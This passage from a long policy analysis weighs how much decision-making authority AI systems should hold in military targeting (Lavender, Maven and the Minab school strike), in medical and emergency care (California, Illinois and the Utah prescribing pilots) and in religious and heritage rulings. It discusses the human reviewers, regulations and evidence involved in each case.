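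Speed also helps with tasks other than choosing targets. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan cites an Air Force general who credits AI with getting threat warnings to aircrews in two or three seconds instead of twenty or thirty minutes. A slower, more carefully considered warning would be useless to a pilot about to be hit by a missile. Brennan supports the technology but also wants analysts who know when to question it.

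### Lavender

The best-known claim about hasty approval comes from the war in Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the magazine +972, described an AI system that the Israeli army used to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants whom it might kill. According to the passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the system's lists and did not require them to examine the intelligence behind each name. One source said that officers often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, enough to confirm that the person was a man. Another source, quoted by Common Dreams, spoke of "just a few seconds".

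The investigation also put the system's error rate at about 10%. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the army replied that the data was only advisory and that humans still made the key decisions. The army's reply does not contradict the sources, because an officer who approves a name in 20 seconds is still part of the process and the system's output is formally advice.

If the sources are right, these approvals fail the tests for time and for independent information. Checking that the target is a man catches only one kind of mistake. Suppose Lavender marked 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and ten of those 100 were women. The check would take the ten women off the list but leave the 90 wrongly marked men. An officer who knew about the 10% error rate still could not tell which men they were.

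A later paper, *What is Human in Judgment?*, says the early reports that operators had only seconds were "likely incorrect", citing a 2024 article by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin. It says the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept under Israel's rules of engagement. The claim appears in a footnote, in a paper on another subject, and the footnote gives no alternative review time. It carries some weight because two of the three scholars who wrote the paper have long studied how armed forces use AI, but it does not settle how long officers took.

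The two accounts assign blame differently. If officers approved names without scrutiny because a computer supplied them, the human decision was missing at the point of approval. If commanders chose how certain the system had to be, knowing roughly how many people it would wrongly mark at that level, then people did decide. By the philosophers' standard, those commanders may well have been in control, and the deaths of wrongly marked people would result from their policy, so they could not blame the machine.

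Both accounts could also be partly true. Commanders might have set the required level of confidence, and officers below them might then have approved names within seconds. In that case the commanders made one decision about everyone on the list, and the officers added very little to it. Michael Santoro, who wants people to settle the balance of errors before a system goes to war, would accept that structure in principle. But under his argument, a commander who accepts one wrong name in ten has to defend that figure in public and cannot use the officer's approval as an excuse.

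### Maven in the war with Iran

Palantir, a US data company, built the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports in one program. The system suggests targets and helps staff rank them and choose weapons, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). It also takes in summaries from language models such as Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, was in dispute with the Pentagon over the terms of use.

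The scale of the campaign is well documented. The Washington Institute reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The claims about speed are harder to interpret because they probably describe different steps, and none of them gives the time a person spent reviewing a target. Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and later in the same statement that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen "from weeks to hours". According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), sources told Bloomberg that work on lists of proposed targets fell from hours to minutes.

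The Pentagon also has not published the number of reviewers, the share of proposed targets they refused, or how often the system was wrong. Without this information, outsiders make opposite claims about how quickly officers review strikes. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, calls the windows for review "exceedingly small" in O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) calls the belief that officers approve strikes in seconds one of the most persistent misunderstandings of the war.

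The pace of the strikes does not show who is right. The imaginary headquarters with 20 reviewers would have had 12 minutes for each of the 1,000 targets on the first day, and 35 minutes for each at the 38-day average of about 340 targets a day. The real number of reviewers could have been much larger or smaller, and they presumably also looked at targets that nobody struck. Many Iranian sites had been on American lists for years, so much of the checking may have been done before the war. A careful review was possible at this pace, and the Pentagon could show whether it happened by releasing a few numbers.

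One strike has received far more scrutiny than the rest. On the first day of the war, two US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, southern Iran, and killed 157 people, including 123 children, according to a UN fact-finding mission cited by EconoTimes. The Pentagon had still not released its own findings by late November, O'Connor notes, so accounts of the cause depend on unnamed officials.

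Bloomberg's sources said that military records still labelled the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, that Maven included it among the recommended targets, and that some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Albergotti's sources started from the same outdated record but blamed people instead. They said the site was probably on a list that analysts had compiled over decades, and that the analysts missed a new wall and a separate entrance in satellite images, as well as public information about the school, which an internet search could have found.

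This record fails the tracking condition much as the program that looked for snow did. The building would have carried the label "Revolutionary Guard" whether it held soldiers or schoolgirls, so any person or machine relying on that label could not respond to the children's presence.

The main problem may have been a lack of independent information rather than a lack of time in the final review. Albergotti writes that, under usual practice, people would have reviewed the target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. But if they looked at the current image without an older one to compare it with, they had little reason to doubt the label. Without independent information, reviewers could have made the same mistake in a full hour as in 72 seconds.

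Other reports suggest that the necessary information existed but either did not reach the right people or did not stop them. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unseen because military computer systems did not share data, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder. Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, even though the targeting platform contained alerts about it, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If that is true, officials overrode the software's alerts, and a stricter rule about human approval would not have corrected that failure of human judgement under pressure.

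Albergotti concludes that AI would probably not have made this error, because it can compare many more images and documents than people can. Software set up to make those comparisons might well have found the school. But if Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven recommended the site based on the old record and so passed the error on. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that the main danger of such systems is that they amplify existing failures. An outdated label does more damage when a headquarters can act on a thousand labels in a day.

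David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision to strike the school. He may well be right, but that would be true whether an officer studied the site for an hour or clicked through a list.

There is little data on whether such tools reduce civilian deaths overall. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined the US military's early experiments with AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm. Civilian harm rose after the technology arrived, although the rise could have other causes, such as a change in the number or type of strikes. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was failing to check the results afterwards, because without those checks nobody can say whether the tools help.

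### Blame and reassurance

The officer who approved the Minab strike may have seen an official label and a matching recommendation from a computer. If the inquiry names that officer, they could become a "moral crumple zone", as Karen Yeung warned. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argued that an operator who takes the blame similarly protects the technology and the institution behind it.

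The tracing condition is a partial remedy, because it can hold people responsible for earlier decisions, although an officer at a screen would still be the easiest person to find. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, if a commander sets a pace that leaves 72 seconds for each target, the commander is largely responsible for what reviewers miss. At Minab, whoever cut the staff of the civilian-harm team might also be responsible, since its specialists did not assess the site before the strike, according to Bloomberg. Santoro adds in his Modern War Institute article that military law already separates honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, and that courts could apply the same distinctions to the engineers and officials who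 build and buy a system.

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, makes a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee such systems and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight they require. As a result, he argued, the requirement itself does harm, because it reassures the public and lets agencies adopt systems they could not otherwise defend. Green wrote about civilian government, but his argument closely fits targeting, where both the Israeli army and Admiral Cooper answered questions about AI by saying that humans decide.

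In the earlier example, reviewers with 72 seconds caught one wrong target in five, which lowered the error rate only from 10% to about 8%. If a commander would use the system only with reviewers, the review has made hundreds of wrong strikes possible and prevented a smaller number. If the commander would have used the system anyway, the review saves lives and is worth keeping. Green's argument therefore depends on what an institution would do without the rule, and in wartime it might use the system without review.

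He wants agencies to show, before they adopt a system, that it suits the task and that people can really oversee it, and to let the public review the evidence. He does not propose removing people and leaving the algorithm in charge. An armed force could gather such evidence in an exercise by slipping known errors into a list of targets, including a base that has become a school, and counting how many its officers reject at the pace they would face in war. Training might raise that number, since West Point cadets handled an algorithm's advice somewhat better than the public did. But somebody has to run the exercises and act on the results, and the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026, the month the war began, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

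## Medical and emergency decisions

Medical regulators come closer than armies to meeting Ben Green's demand for evidence in advance, because they set separate limits for each kind of decision. California bars insurers from letting software refuse a treatment, Illinois bars therapists from letting software counsel clients, and Utah allows software to prescribe acne cream.

### Decisions that only a clinician may make

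American health insurers often review a treatment before they agree to pay for it, and can refuse if they judge it medically unnecessary. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), an insurer's software may not "deny, delay, or modify health care services" on the basis of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may make that decision, and they must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. A health plan that wilfully breaks the rule commits a crime.

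The list leaves out approvals. An insurer could apparently let software approve easy requests at once and send the doubtful ones to a doctor. But the next sentence of the statute reserves every "determination of medical necessity" to clinicians, so a strict reader might object to automatic approvals too. It makes sense to treat the two errors differently, because a wrong refusal saves the insurer money and may lead to a patient's death, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money.

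The law makes no exception for emergencies. Insurers normally have up to five business days to decide, but no more than 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat. The regulator can fine an insurer that misses the deadline, but the section does not make the request automatically approved. Automatic approval would protect a dying patient better than a fine.

The statute also sets no minimum time for the doctor's review. An insurer whose doctors spent 72 seconds on each refusal could claim to comply, so the four tests for officers who approve targets apply here too. Tanya Spirtos, president of the California Medical Association, said in a statement published by the California State Senate that AI should never replace a trained physician's "expertise and compassion". Her members have a professional interest in that view, but insurers have at least as strong an interest in refusals.

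In 2025, the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* went further by prohibiting licensed therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, produce treatment plans that the therapist has not reviewed and approved, or detect emotions or mental states. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that are not presented as therapy, but it has no exemption for emergencies.

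Two of these rules protect the therapist's decision, but the others restrict much more than that. A therapist could make every decision herself and still break the law by letting a program reassure a client between sessions. Read literally, the act would also stop her from using software to look for signs of suicidal thinking in messages that arrive while she is asleep. The program would decide nothing, and she cannot read the messages until morning. Joseph Weizenbaum would probably have accepted that result, since he objected to machines in psychiatry even where they helped. But this restriction is the weakest part of the act for anyone who wants a ban in order to prevent deaths.

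### Utah's acne pilot

Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office and the agency that regulates a profession can together temporarily waive a state rule for one company. In October 2026, the office began a one-year pilot in which software from Nolla Health diagnoses acne and prescribes treatment for it. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

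The software examines photographs of the patient's face and answers to medical questions, then chooses from a short list of treatments regulators have already approved. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the list contains only low-risk drugs for the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The software may not prescribe pills. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

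ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of supervision.

| Stage | What the physician does | Who settles the prescription |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves each prescription before it goes out | The physician |
| Second stage, covering 500 patients | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the software has issued them | The software |
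| After that | Reviews a sample every week | The software |

The state's account differs in the details. In it, two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage, and the later reviews are weekly and then monthly, with the monthly sample covering at least 10% of prescriptions. In both accounts, AI authority begins in the second stage, and the pilot skips the arrangement in which a person can veto an AI decision before it takes effect, so a physician who finds a mistake the next day can only correct it.

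The state will let Nolla move to the second stage only if physicians have agreed with the software at least 95% of the time and the software has not missed a single case it should have turned away. If a patient suffers a severe reaction, the company must report it within 24 hours and return to full physician review. This fail-safe of giving the decision back to a person is easy to use when the patient can wait a week for treatment, as with acne cream.

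Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations in earlier cases. Agreement doesn't establish accuracy, because the clinicians may have been wrong in some of the cases where they disagreed, and a physician who sees the software's answer first may approve it too readily. The number of cases is also small. By a statistical rule of thumb, a system that makes no dangerous mistakes in 100 cases could still have a true error rate of up to about 3%. After 500 cases without a dangerous mistake, the upper limit falls to 0.6%, which may be acceptable for a skin cream but would be alarming for a drug that can stop the heart.

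Sampling is even worse at finding rare errors. If the software issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and five are harmful, a physician who checks a random tenth of them has a 59% chance of seeing none of the five. Patients might notice a harmful one first, since a rash is hard to miss, and they can stop using the cream.

Every prescription goes out under a physician's licence, though in the later stages the physician may never have seen it. Patients therefore have someone to hold responsible, but the physician could become a moral crumple zone, blamed for errors they had little control over. The state has reduced that risk by making the company answerable as well. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm its software causes, and the office requires companies in its pilots to carry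 insurance or self-insure.

Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises unanswered questions under federal law, including whether the software is a medical device that needs federal review and whether only a licensed human may prescribe these drugs.

### The dispute over repeat prescriptions

An earlier Utah pilot shows how hard it is to choose the thresholds. Since October 2025, software from Doctronic has handled renewals of prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot covers 191 drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control. At first, Doctronic could apply to leave the full physician review stage after 250 prescriptions in total, little more than one per drug. The state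 later required 250 for each group of drugs. It also dropped flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative found in some headache pills.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal, so the pilot was already operating safely. That was a fair answer about the first phase, but the board was worried about the later stage, when the software would authorise renewals by itself. The board could not force a suspension because its role is advisory. It has since set up a working group that discusses new proposals with the AI office.

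According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the state says that none of the incidents reported so far in the Doctronic pilot posed more than a "minor-to-moderate risk" to patients. But these reports come from a phase in which physicians could catch mistakes before a patient received a drug.

John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that patients are at risk whenever someone makes clinical decisions without proper physician oversight. But Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 Americans die preventably each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Pavelle sells a product meant to address this problem, and his figure does not show how many of these deaths easier renewals would prevent. Still, *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman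 Spogli Institute, notes that people in areas with few doctors do run out of medicine. A rule that only doctors can renew prescriptions does not help patients who cannot get an appointment.

### Why acne cream comes first

Utah's AI office says it is less willing to test uses of AI where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. It has excluded controlled drugs, emergency care and unstable patients from its pilots, though it rules out nothing permanently. The pilots depend on the task being narrow and on errors being reversible and countable.

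| Decision | Can someone undo a mistake? | How narrow is the task? | Can someone measure the errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acne cream | Usually, by stopping it | One condition, a few drugs | Yes, against physicians' choices |
| Repeat prescription | Often, if somebody notices in time | 191 drugs, no new treatments | Yes, for each group of drugs |
| Refusal to pay for treatment | Only if the patient can wait for an appeal | Almost any treatment | Partly, from appeals |
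| Therapy | Sometimes | Whatever the client brings up | With difficulty, since therapists disagree |

The columns sometimes support different conclusions. A bad therapy session may be easier to correct than a missed drug interaction, so reversibility alone would not explain why Illinois is stricter than Utah. The difference has more to do with how broad the task is and how hard it is to define an error. The Illinois ban also makes it harder to learn what counts as an error, because therapists in the state cannot run a trial like Utah's.

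Deciding who gets an intensive-care bed does badly on all but one of these tests. Dr Amin's choice is narrow, but nobody can undo a death, and nobody can count errors until people agree on which patient should get the bed. A regulator who followed Utah's approach would allow AI to make her decision only very late, if ever.

### What ambulance crews say about stress

The slow, staged approach is of little use in emergencies, where patients are unstable and there may be no physician to consult. For *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 American emergency medical clinicians in June and July 2025 about their work and what AI might do in it. Nine were paramedics and 16 were emergency medical technicians, who have less training. The interviews lasted 22 to 63 minutes, and two researchers coded the transcripts separately, with strong agreement.

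Nine participants challenged the idea that people rise to the occasion in a crisis. One said, "We all fall to the level of our training", and described deferring to protocols when a call became stressful. Another described tunnel vision, in which focusing on the most urgent task makes a clinician miss something else. In an earlier experiment that Hou and colleagues cite, paramedics in a stressful simulated heart emergency still completed their well-rehearsed checklists, but their communication, memory of the case and overall performance got worse.

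This weakens one argument for keeping machines out. If a frightened paramedic mostly follows a protocol written in calm conditions, software could follow it too, without getting tunnel vision. But someone first has to see which protocol fits, and nineteen of the 25 described information getting worse on its way from the caller to the crew. One technician had answered calls for abdominal pain and found patients in full cardiac arrest. Software that relied on the dispatcher's notes would have started the wrong protocol.

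Nineteen also worried about AI making mistakes or inventing facts, 11 about losing their autonomy, and nine about who would be liable. One paramedic said that if the AI chose the wrong protocol, "I'm still the one" who would answer for it. Yet the group wanted help with much of the work, including calculating doses, tracking the steps in a protocol and checking drugs before giving them. They rarely suggested using AI when arriving at the scene or first making contact with a patient.

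The study records opinions about AI systems that were mostly hypothetical, and nobody observed the crews at work. The 12 technicians with the most basic certification averaged less than two and a half years of experience. The results are better evidence of how crews understand their own work than of how they would perform with AI.

### When nobody can reach a clinician

Automated external defibrillators already decide whether to give a treatment that could save a life. The device, found on the wall of many offices and stations, analyses the heart's rhythm and allows a shock only if it would help. Some models deliver the shock themselves after a warning. The task is very narrow, and engineers can test the device on recorded heart rhythms. The patient will almost certainly die if nobody acts, so a law that made bystanders wait for a doctor would kill people.

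Mass-casualty triage, which means sorting the injured by how urgently they need treatment, is harder because it involves choosing between patients. Suppose a train derails and injures 40 people, 12 of whom will die within the hour unless someone treats them. The radio is dead, and the first ambulance is an hour away. Six uninjured passengers with first-aid kits can treat two people each, and treatment saves three in four of those who would otherwise die. One passenger has a triage program on her phone that works offline.

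| How the passengers choose 12 people to treat | Urgent cases among the 12 | Lives saved on average |
|---|---|---|
| They wait for a clinician | None treated | 0 |
| They use their own judgement | 6 | 4.5 |
| They follow the program | 9 | 6.75 |

With no clinician present, a rule that reserved triage to clinicians would leave the choice to six frightened passengers, who are no more qualified than the program. On these invented figures, an average of 2.25 more people would die. This is the best argument against enforcing a ban here, and it resembles the case of the unconscious pilot. A ban on AI authority might not apply, since the passengers could ignore the program. But they cannot check its ranking, so their control would not be very meaningful.

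Supporters of the ban have two serious replies. One is that nobody has measured how the program performs in a real disaster, and its mistakes may come all at once, like those of a fleet of driverless cars. A program that misreads quiet people in poor light as stable could misrank most of the urgent cases. Suppose this fault leaves only two urgent cases among the 12, so that 1.5 lives are saved. The program would have to fail that badly in more than 43% of disasters before the passengers did better without it. That seems unlikely for a well-tested program, but the passengers could not tell whether theirs had been well tested.

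The other reply is that an exception written for when there is "no clinician available" would cover a hospital that has cut its night staff as well as a train crash in a remote valley. If software may decide whenever no doctor answers, a hospital can save money by employing so few doctors that requests often go unanswered. Unlike the passengers in the crash, Dr Amin's hospital could solve the problem by paying for a second doctor on call, without giving the system any authority.

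So a ban should probably not apply in the valley, provided that regulators define the situation beforehand. They could limit the exception to cases where something outside the operator's control has cut off access to every clinician, and require the operator to report each use for review. They would also need evidence from drills, because Utah's pilots exclude emergencies.

Even then, a sensible limit would let the program rank people for treatment but leave any decision to give up on someone to a person. Some triage systems include a category for people so badly injured that treating them would lead to other deaths. If the program puts someone in that category, the passengers may never check on them again, whereas they can still turn to someone ranked thirteenth if they finish early or that person gets worse. Leaving the decision to a person will sometimes waste effort on a patient who cannot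 survive, and another patient may die as a result. That risk seems acceptable for now because there is so little evidence about the program's errors.

### Whether doctors keep their skills

A rule that reserves a decision for doctors works only if they can still make it well. If crews perform only as well as they were trained, losing skills is a risk. Nine of the 25 clinicians in the study by Hou and colleagues feared that relying on AI would erode skills, especially among beginners.

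The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to highlight possible growths. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the centres introduced AI, the doctors used it for some patients and not for others. The study compared the colonoscopies they performed without AI in the three months before the introduction with those in the three months after.

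Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. This is a fall of 6 percentage points, or about 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000 examined. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

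The drop may also have causes other than chance or lost skill. Nobody assigned patients at random, so those examined without AI may have differed from the earlier group in ways the analysis did not capture. The centres also performed far more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 in all, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. In that period the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with AI, also below the original rate. If AI helps doctors find growths, as trials have generally shown, that result suggests that something besides lost skill had changed. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose so much ability, though they could have lost the habit of searching the whole screen for themselves.

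Loss of skill is therefore a plausible risk of unknown size, and it affects both sides of the argument about bans. Doctors at a hospital that uses AI advice every day may be unable to take over when the system fails, even if the rules always put them in charge. Hou and colleagues suggest using AI guidance on routine calls for training, withdrawing it as clinicians gain experience and keeping it to a minimum in emergencies. Endoscopists could similarly perform every fifth colonoscopy without AI. If the gap between 25.3% and 22.4% reflects the help that AI gives, they would miss adenomas in about six more patients per 1,000, and a hospital would have to decide whether keeping its doctors' skills is worth those missed adenomas.

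## Cultural decisions: competence and the right to decide

Utah could let software prescribe acne cream because physicians could check its choices and count its mistakes. Mistakes in religious rulings are much harder to count. Some religious scholars also hold that a ruling is valid partly because of who gives it, so even a machine that always had the right answer could not give a valid one.

Tennis used to work the same way. A spectator might see that a ball was out, but for most of the sport's history only officials on the court could make the call. Tournaments then changed their rules, and since 2025 a machine has called the lines at Wimbledon. The argument from office therefore depends on the rules about who may hold the office. Tennis could change its rules, but religious communities often believe that nobody alive may change theirs.

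### An answer that is not a fatwa

A fatwa is a qualified Muslim scholar's answer to a question about Islamic law. The scholar is called a mufti. A fatwa usually does not bind people as a court's judgment would, but many arrange their lives by it. Suppose Layla's husband shouts during a quarrel that he divorces her, and she wants to know whether they are still married. That night a chatbot tells her that they are. The next morning a mufti asks what exactly her husband said and how angry he was, and then gives her the same answer. According to the argument from office, Layla had no fatwa until the morning:

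1. An answer is a fatwa only if a mufti gives it.
2. A mufti must be an accountable Muslim, meaning someone whom God's law binds and who must answer for breaking it.
3. No AI system is accountable in this sense.
4. So no AI system can issue a fatwa, even if its answer is correct.

The clearest version comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, a signed article by the Jordanian mufti Farhan (2025) on the website of Jordan's fatwa department. He writes that scholars unanimously require accountability. He also believes that God helps a God-fearing scholar judge correctly, and asks how such inspiration could reach "a lifeless machine". No test could settle that question for someone who does not share his faith.

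This argument is harder to avoid than the one from political legitimacy, because muftis who accept Farhan's premises have no power to waive the conditions of their office. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) permits AI by default, subject to six conditions, and recommends studying whether AI could have legal personality. That status would not qualify an AI to be a mufti, since companies already have it and nobody thinks they can be muftis.

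### Mistakes or lack of standing

The official rulings in Egypt and Jordan rely much more on the claim that AI makes mistakes. In *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*, Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta, the state's fatwa authority, ruled that Muslims may not rely on AI for a fatwa. It listed the qualifications of a mufti, including accountability, but based its conclusion mostly on how the programs perform. It said that their answers may be right, wrong or contrary to established rulings, and that the programs follow no sound method and cannot adjust to changes in custom. It concluded that "no current applications" match the flexibility of a trained person.

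In January 2026 Dar Al-Ifta also forbade people to rely entirely on AI to interpret the Quran. Aaj News' *Egypt's Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (2026) gives the risk of conjecture and inaccuracy as the reason. According to Al-Anbat News' *Jordanian Islamic Authority Warns Against AI-Driven Religious Edicts*, Jordan's department similarly said in its own ruling that AI programs collect material from fatwa websites without separating the correct from the incorrect, and that they cannot understand the questioner's circumstances.

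But a chatbot can already ask Layla what her husband said and how angry he was. It gets only her side of the quarrel, as would a mufti on the telephone. If its answers became as reliable as a good mufti's, Dar Al-Ifta would have to reconsider its position or find another reason for it, while Farhan's argument would be unaffected.

Some arguments concern both competence and the right to decide. About Islam's *Can AI Be Used for Islamic Fatwas and Fiqh?* (2025) appeals to *isnad*, the chain of scholars through whom religious knowledge has passed. The chain makes errors less likely and gives each scholar standing as the student of another. A system that cited every source accurately might also make errors less likely, but it would lack the standing that comes from having studied under a scholar.

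In *Resolving Family Issues*, Egypt's Grand Mufti, Nazir ‘Ayyad, distinguishes the ability to produce an answer from "the authority to issue a fatwa", and adds that AI does not bear a mufti's responsibility. He also thinks that questions like Layla's often need more than a ruling. The Quran tells families to appoint an arbiter from each side when a marriage is breaking down. A chatbot's quick answer that a divorce has taken effect could end a marriage that relatives might have saved, and nobody in Layla's position needs an answer within seconds.

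Under the argument from office, a mufti may still use AI. In *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Issuing Fatwas*, another signed article on the Jordanian department's site, Al-Sharif (2026) would let muftis use it to collect scholars' opinions, index evidence and search earlier fatwas. He says they may not delegate the fatwa itself or pass on a ruling without understanding its context and likely effects. He also says they should tell the questioner that AI was only a tool, and use it on major new problems only to understand the facts.

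His requirement of understanding matters because without it a mufti could satisfy the argument just by signing the fatwa. Dubai's IACAD, the government department for Islamic affairs, issued more than 134,000 fatwas in the first half of 2025, or about 740 a day. If 30 muftis shared that work and each worked an eight-hour day, they would have about 19 minutes for each question. If software wrote the drafts and the department kept only five muftis, they would have just over three minutes. Every fatwa would still carry a mufti's name, but it would be doubtful whether he had understood Layla's case.

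People who do not recognise the office of mufti have no reason to accept the argument, and a secular state should not enforce it on them. Muftis also have a professional interest in a rule that only muftis may answer religious questions. Neither point refutes the argument for believers, but both suggest that this kind of prohibition should come from the community it binds.

### Dubai, Cairo and Qom

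Some religious institutions have pursued AI projects themselves. Dubai's Islamic affairs department announced a "Virtual Ifta" service in October 2019, and the Al-Azhar Fatwa Global Centre in Cairo announced an AI project three months later. *Artificial Intelligence on Sunni Islam's Fatwa Issuance in Dubai and Egypt* (Tsourlaki, 2022) found that both reflected a competition over religious authority. In Iran, the Qom Seminary, the largest Shia institution, partnered with the city's main AI research centre.

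Pimentel's *Chat GPMufti*, an analysis for the US think tank CSIS written when ChatGPT was fairly new, describes mixed results. Dubai closed its service within two years because the government had turned to commercial uses of AI. In Egypt, the government's interest in AI worsened an existing dispute with religious leaders over state interference in their work. The minister of religious endowments had tried using AI to write a sermon and rated the result eight out of ten, and the cabinet's media centre then had to deny rumours that AI would replace the imams who write Friday sermons. Iranian clerics presented AI as one more tool for scholars.

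On this account, the Dubai service closed because of commercial priorities that had little to do with doctrine. It might have survived if the government had stayed interested. By September 2025 the department's public tone was more cautious. Sharjah24 (2025) reports that Omar Al Jumaili, one of the department's experts, praised AI for speeding up legal research but called for controls against "total reliance on smart systems".

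The Egyptian dispute is also a reminder that human authorities can use a machine against one another. If a ministry chose the software that wrote every sermon, it would gain power over what imams preach. A rule that "a human must decide" would not protect the imams, because a minister is human too, so they would need a rule that names imams as the people who decide.

Individual believers can weaken the limit by consulting muftis less, even if the rule about who may be a mufti stays the same. ‘Ayyad observes that people now type into a phone questions they would once have taken to a parent, an elder or a scholar. When Pimentel wrote, ChatGPT declined to issue fatwas. *Digital Authority and Islamic Legal Reasoning*, a study of answers about yoga, later compared ChatGPT's fatwas with those of scholars, and it describes Muslims around the world increasingly asking chatbots for guidance.

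Telling believers to avoid chatbots is unlikely to work, and ‘Ayyad says it is not enough. He wants scholars to communicate in new ways and to teach young people when to consult a person about an answer on a screen. *Fatwā and AI*, a literature review, favours a partnership that makes fatwas easier to obtain but keeps the mufti's judgement. For someone in a town without a scholar, software that forwarded the question to a mufti elsewhere would improve access without weakening the mufti's role.

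### Who may list, restore or return heritage

When a state lists a building or an object as heritage, it declares that the thing matters to the public and usually restricts what the owner may do with it. Software might perfectly predict which buildings the people of a town would choose to list, but that prediction would not replace their decision, just as a perfect election forecast does not replace the vote. According to the argument from self-determination, a community has a right to make the choice because choosing what to keep is part of deciding what kind of community it is.

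*The Benevento Charter*, from an Italian research project led by Vera Fanti, partly follows this reasoning. It says the final decision to declare something heritage should belong to humans with "the necessary skills and adequate experience". It also recommends that officials consider contributions from the groups who care about the object and explain how AI influenced the assessment. The charter calls all of this "desirable" and has no legal force.

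The Council of Europe's *Guidelines given the latest technological developments, such as AI* (2024) suggest policies that its member states "may wish to follow". They ask governments to tell the public that AI "cannot replace human participation", but do not reserve any particular decision for people. UNESCO's independent expert group on AI and culture published a report in September 2025. NEMO's *Expert report explores how AI is transforming culture* lists the report's three imperatives, none of which names a decision that a person must make: respect cultural sovereignty and creators' rights, protect diversity against uniform algorithms and dominant platforms, and keep human creativity central.

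| Decision | *The Benevento Charter* | Council of Europe | UNESCO's expert group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing | A qualified person decides | Care: human oversight and transparency | Care: respect for cultural sovereignty |
| Restoration | Care: impact assessments and audits | Care: human oversight and transparency | Care: respect for cultural sovereignty |
| Return | Care: a right to request human review | Care: human oversight and transparency | Care: respect for cultural sovereignty |

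It is odd that listing is the only decision reserved for humans. A government can remove a building from a register later, but if it fails to list one, the owner may demolish it. Restoration can be just as final. Software might propose a replacement for a saint's face that is missing from a fresco. The proposal does no harm on a screen, and the Council of Europe welcomes digital reconstruction of damaged works. But once a restorer paints the face on the wall, later generations may never see the fresco without it. If irreversibility justifies a human decision about listing, it justifies one about physical restoration at least as strongly.

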